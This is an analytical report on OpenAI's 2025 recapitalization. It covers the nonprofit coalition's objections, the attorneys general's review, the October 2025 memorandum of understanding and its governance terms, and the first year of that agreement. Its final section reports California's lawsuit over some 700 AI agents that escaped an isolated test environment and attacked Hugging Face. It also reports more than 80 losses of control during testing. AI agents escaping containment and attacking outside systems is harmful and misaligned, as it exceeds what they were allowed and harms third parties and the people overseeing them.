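The May decision did not satisfy the coalition, which wanted the money outside OpenAI's control. San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up* quotes the foundation's chief executive, Fred Blackwell, objecting that the announcement did not address "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit". A nonprofit could hardly have that independence while controlling the company and holding much of its own wealth in the company's shares.

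Two of the coalition's members, The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation, exist because California made health insurers pay when they became for-profit businesses. The Endowment's money came from Blue Cross of California, the precedent that Public Citizen had cited. State regulators first approved the insurer's 1993 transfer of assets to its subsidiary, WellPoint, without requiring anything for charity, then decided that they had failed to protect the nonprofit's assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million. The regulators refused, hired independent consultants to advise on the valuation, and eventually secured more than $3.2 billion for two foundations, one of them the Endowment, as Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004) recounts.

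The final sum was 32 times the first offer, which is a good argument for an independent valuation. The precedent is a weaker guide to what OpenAI owed. Regulators had required Blue Cross to dedicate its 80 percent stake in WellPoint to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996). OpenAI's nonprofit instead held a capped stake and a right to distant profits above the investors' caps, which are much harder to value than shares. The agency that pressed Blue Cross also regulated health plans, which lends some support to OpenAI's lawyers' objection that those cases depended on health care law.

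The coalition also wanted the kind of separation the health foundations had. OpenAI's nonprofit and its business still had largely overlapping boards after the recapitalization. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

### The attorneys general's letter on ChatGPT

On September 5, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT, especially for children and teenagers. They had met the company's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, earlier that week, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Their letter cited a murder-suicide in Connecticut and the suicide of a young Californian after prolonged conversations with the chatbot. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, according to the Associated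 Press report carried by the Tribune.

The two attorneys general based their demand on charity law. They wrote that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). If the charity exists so that AI benefits humanity, a dangerous product is evidence that it is failing in its purpose, so officials reviewing the company's reorganization could also demand changes to its chatbot. The letter was a warning, and no court had found that ChatGPT caused the deaths the letter cited.

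Taylor answered that OpenAI was "fully committed" to addressing the concerns, and the company promised parental controls. Later that month Bonta pointed out that the restructuring gave OpenAI a reason beyond users' safety to make such changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Until the review ended, officials could sue to stop the deal, so OpenAI had to consider how they would view its conduct.

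### The Journal's report of September 8

Three days after the letter, the Journal reported that the opposition had alarmed OpenAI's executives, that about $19 billion of funding was at risk, and that executives had discussed leaving California.

SFist, a San Francisco news site, quotes the Journal's description of the executives as "rattled". *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Weighs California Exit Amid State’s Scrutiny Of For-Profit Plan* (Malik) reports that they had not expected such resistance and worried particularly about Bonta's investigation. The Journal attributed this to unnamed sources, and outsiders can't easily check a claim about executives' mood. But OpenAI acted as if it took its opponents seriously. It had pledged $50 million to community organizations and hired advisers with ties to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to *‘Catastrophic’ Stakes* (Ticong, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders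 have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* adds that people inside OpenAI saw the May concession as a necessary setback for Altman and his investors.

The $19 billion was nearly half of OpenAI's recent funding. The fullest account, PYMNTS's *Pressure Grows on OpenAI as Restructuring Deadline Nears* (2025), relays that some of it would turn into debt if OpenAI failed to restructure and some might disappear. The published terms of the two funding rounds give about the same figure. SoftBank paid $22.5 billion of its own money in December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). If OpenAI had missed the deadline, SoftBank would have owed only $10 billion, a reduction of $12.5 billion. Adding the $6.6 billion of notes from October 2024, which would have become debt, gives $19.1 billion.

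The match may be a coincidence, but it fits the description of money partly lost and partly converted. If it is not a coincidence, PYMNTS simplified the timing by tying the whole sum to the end of 2025, since the 2024 investors had given OpenAI two years. Either way, the Journal's figure is consistent with the contracts, but OpenAI would not necessarily have lost that money, because investors could have extended their deadlines or negotiated new terms.

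The Journal's most disputed claim was that executives had discussed leaving California as a "last-ditch" option if Bonta blocked the restructuring. OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). Loizos (2025), in *OpenAI denies that it’s weighing a ‘last-ditch’ California exit amid regulatory pressure*, also reported that the company had no such plans.

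That statement does not contradict the Journal. Executives can discuss what they would do if a regulator blocked them and never make a plan to do it, and OpenAI did not deny in the statement that the discussions took place. SFist went further in its paraphrase, reporting that a spokesperson denied a move was "under consideration", but even that denial concerns the present and doesn't rule out earlier conversations.

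Moving would have been difficult because OpenAI's researchers work mainly in San Francisco, and it might not have helped much. Bonta would not necessarily have lost his authority over the charity, and he could have sued before OpenAI left. Jennings would have kept her authority over the Delaware nonprofit wherever its offices were. The idea made more sense as political pressure on a state that wanted to keep a large employer. Someone at OpenAI would therefore have had a motive to mention it to a reporter, even though the company had a motive to disown it.

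In October Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won. He probably asked for it because the possibility of a move had been raised, but the Journal's own story had already raised it by then.

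## October 2025: the settlement and its first year

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on October 28, 2025. Its memorandum of understanding (MOU) with California's attorney general is dated one day earlier. The business became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to choose the company's directors and to stop the release of a dangerous model. It lost the authority it had held since 2019 to manage the business.

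### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit exchanged its old financial rights for 26 percent of the PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft took about 27 percent, and employees and other investors took the rest. The profit cap ended. The nonprofit also received a warrant for more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

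The nonprofit's stake implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion, so the warrant would take effect at a valuation of roughly $5 trillion if OpenAI issued no new shares. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a newsletter article published the day of the announcement, cites a report by The Information that the extra shares could then be worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Whether the nonprofit got a good deal depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. The nonprofit's direct stake in the capped-profit company was about 2 percent, according to a 2023 Reuters report that Not For Private Gain cites. At a $500 billion valuation, that stake would be worth $10 billion. The nonprofit also had a claim on profits above the caps, but those profits might be many years away. If OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, the nonprofit's new 26 percent stake is much better than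 the old arrangement.

The comparison reverses if OpenAI becomes far more valuable than any company today. Obsolete uses the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about AGI to calculate a value of $30.9 trillion. Microsoft's old cap, reportedly $92 billion, would have been about 0.3 percent of that, and most of the value would have gone to the nonprofit. Microsoft's 27 percent stake would be worth about $8.3 trillion before any dilution. The calculation is speculative, but OpenAI created the cap for outcomes like this.

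In December 2026, The New York Times reported that a new tax filing showed the nonprofit had become the largest charity in the United States, with about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides the total into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. The warrant therefore seems to make up about a sixth of the nonprofit's reported wealth, but it will be worth nothing unless the share price rises tenfold.

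The nonprofit gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02 percent of those assets. 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, adds that the nonprofit approved $1 billion in grants in the most recent eight months of 2026 and had paid out several hundred million. When the recapitalization closed, OpenAI had promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI's risks, with no timetable. The slow start is weak evidence of neglect, because nearly all the nonprofit's money is in shares of a company that has not gone public.

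### How the nonprofit's control works

The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. This stock is separate from the nonprofit's 26 percent stake, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. The MOU confirms the vetoes OpenAI had offered in May over a new mission or a sale of the company. It also requires the nonprofit's written approval before the PBC issues more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, creates other shares that can vote for directors. Investors therefore can't easily dilute the nonprofit's power.

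Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain found this rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation and warned that investors could use it against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission. That would be hard for now. If every share carries one vote and the nonprofit opposes a removal, about 90 percent of the other shares must support it, so Microsoft alone could block it by abstaining. The nonprofit would also appoint the replacement. But if the nonprofit sold its ordinary shares, it would lose its votes against removal, even if it kept its Class N stock.

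The nonprofit has more direct power over safety decisions. Even if a new model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds, the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards or halt the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee what the MOU calls "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The PBC's certificate also requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding such questions, so they can't weigh the revenue that a delay would cost.

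Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair can't be a director of the PBC but may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

The mission-only rule does not cover ordinary commercial decisions, such as setting prices or signing chip contracts, where OpenAI's directors have only the ordinary PBC duty to balance interests. Not For Private Gain called it unfortunate that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests might also conflict with the mission. The boundary is unclear because the certificate does not define safety and security decisions. Under the MOU, the rule applies to everything the committee decides, so the committee can partly set the boundary by taking up more or fewer matters. A September 2024 board resolution describes the committee's powers more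 fully, but OpenAI had not published it when the critics wrote.

The nonprofit's directors may also be reluctant to use these powers. When the recapitalization closed, all of them except Kolter were also directors of the PBC. The MOU requires annual training for those directors on their separate duties, but the PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide it. A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, and the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Three directors counted as independent, including the chair, Bret Taylor, run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its work, according to research by two watchdog groups cited in Obsolete.

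The warrant creates another conflict. Not For Private Gain warned that a tenfold target with a 15-year deadline would lead the nonprofit to favor speed and could influence the committee's decisions on releases. The mission-only rule bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, but the nonprofit is itself a stockholder, and its directors could convince themselves that a richer nonprofit would serve the mission better.

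### Altman's talks with Bonta

The Journal reported in late October, citing people familiar with the discussions, that private talks between Altman and Bonta had helped produce the settlement. Malik summarizes the story in *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California*, written for the investing site Stocktwits. Altman told Bonta on a call that he wanted OpenAI to stay in California, and that he would neither leave nor sue the state if Bonta blocked the restructuring. Bonta had been ready to sue but held back after OpenAI agreed to several terms. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, also called Bonta to stress that OpenAI was still in the city.

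Altman gave a similar account in public on October 28. He wrote that he had spoken to Bonta two weeks earlier and made clear that OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued". Obsolete wrote that this conflicted with the Journal's September story because executives had told the newspaper OpenAI might leave. But the story, as other outlets summarized it, described internal discussions rather than a threat to Bonta, so it and Altman's account can both be true.

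OpenAI could make officials think about jobs without an explicit threat. According to Malik, it had spent months presenting itself as vital to California's economy. The MOU contains similar language. Although the agreement is about a charity's assets, six of its nine introductory clauses concern OpenAI's ties or benefits to the state, such as "thousands of jobs".

OpenAI's promise to stay in California is weaker in the MOU than in the public statements about it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) calls it a commitment that OpenAI "will remain right here in California". In paragraph 1 of the MOU, OpenAI agrees to keep both headquarters in the state, subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. If the directors concluded that those duties required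 a move, OpenAI could argue that it had kept its promise.

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of California. This matches the three weeks' notice in the Journal's account. The attorney general has no right to refuse consent, but he can use the time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, negotiate or go to court. The nonprofit must give the same notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a charter amendment that weakens its Class N rights.

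### Why the attorneys general did not object

According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings wanted her review to ensure that the safety mission came before the PBC's financial interests, that the nonprofit kept control, and that the nonprofit was treated fairly both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. Her office hired its own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser. This came close to the independent valuation that California's coalition of nonprofits had asked for, but her announcement included no figures from Moelis' work, so outsiders can't check how the bank valued the warrant or the lost claim on profits above the caps.

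Bonta said the concessions ensured that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose and that OpenAI would put safety first. His promise not to object depended on OpenAI's representations, including that the terms were financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit, and on OpenAI having omitted no material fact. He also reserved all his rights, and neither side can end the MOU without the other's written consent.

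The Not For Private Gain organizers called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still considered it contrary to the charity's mission. They most valued the mission-only rule and the committee's power over releases. They thought the power to appoint directors was a weaker safeguard than it looked because the boards overlapped. They also regretted that the nonprofit would no longer govern AGI.

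The critics welcomed the PBC's adoption of OpenAI's Charter, including its promise to help a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings' office called the Charter a key concession. But the PBC's certificate does not include the promise, and the critics concluded that it would have to for the promise to bind the company legally.

The attorneys general also traded broad oversight for specific promises they can enforce and regular meetings. They could previously supervise a charity that managed the whole business, and now they supervise one that appoints directors and rules on safety. They meet twice a year with members of the nonprofit's board and quarterly with senior people from the PBC. This more frequent contact may be worth more than a broader power that officials seldom used, provided that OpenAI tells them what they need to know.

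Other critics cared more about the money. Obsolete called the settlement a relative win on governance and an enormous loss on the profit caps. It quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's view that control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent of the PBC, before any payment for profits above the caps. On that estimate, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake might compensate it for control but leave little or nothing for the profits. But the nonprofit kept some of its control, so it was not owed compensation for all of it.

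### New directors and the public offering

The MOU gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, did not also serve the PBC. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website marking the agreement's first anniversary, called the appointment the bare minimum and suggested it was a public relations move, because it followed an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. The timing does look convenient, but the appointment met the condition, and Christiano has the kind of expertise that Not For Private Gain had asked for.

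The nonprofit's board had grown to 11 members, nine of whom also sat on the PBC's board, so one appointment could not reduce the overlap much. Two of the nine, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July 2026.

The report card overstates its case in places. It says the MOU requires the nonprofit to staff and fund the safety committee properly, but Not For Private Gain had recommended that term and the agreement does not include it. It also criticizes OpenAI for removing "safety" from its mission statement. The MOU protects the mission as worded in the nonprofit's certificate, so new wording elsewhere would not necessarily break the agreement. The four safety teams it lists as dissolved disappeared over roughly two years, starting before the settlement.

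Its evidence on conflicts of interest is more serious. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held shares. In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, the California coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, asked Bonta to revisit the settlement (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the coalition wanted him to investigate the contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. If OpenAI concealed something material before the MOU, it did not meet one of the conditions for Bonta's promise not to object. But OpenAI signed the contract after the MOU, so the timing does not show that it concealed anything beforehand.

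By July 2026 OpenAI had filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public. In the commentary *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar warned investors about Class N stock, through which a charity could choose the company's board even after selling its entire financial stake. The charity must put its mission ahead of the share price. The coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI had fully disclosed these risks.

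Critics of the restructuring had complained that the nonprofit's control was too weak, but here two of them warned investors that it was strong. These claims can both be true, because Class N stock gives the nonprofit a great deal of legal power that directors who also serve the company may never use. Pressure from public shareholders could make them even less willing to use it. The nonprofit's board can also give up the Class N stock altogether.

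### California's lawsuit and the safety committee

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over a cyberattack that July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The agents had escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

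The suit does not appear to rely on the MOU. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the agreement. Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation, restitution, the surrender of profits, and court orders to end the alleged practices. He could bring these claims against a company that had never signed an MOU. The state might still use OpenAI's promises in the MOU as evidence, but that would be different from suing to enforce the agreement or undo the recapitalization.

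The case raises doubts about how well the MOU keeps officials informed. OpenAI had agreed to hold regular meetings and give Bonta's office timely information about its operations, but Bonta still resorted to a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In the complaint, he accuses the company of answering with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

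OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee has ever halted a release. The MOU does not require OpenAI to publish the committee's decisions, so outsiders could mistake a delay it ordered for an ordinary schedule change. The power to halt releases would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents ran on experimental models OpenAI was still testing.

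But the committee also oversees safety during development and can require precautions at that stage. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. If so, either the committee did not know how weak the precautions were or it did not get them fixed in time.
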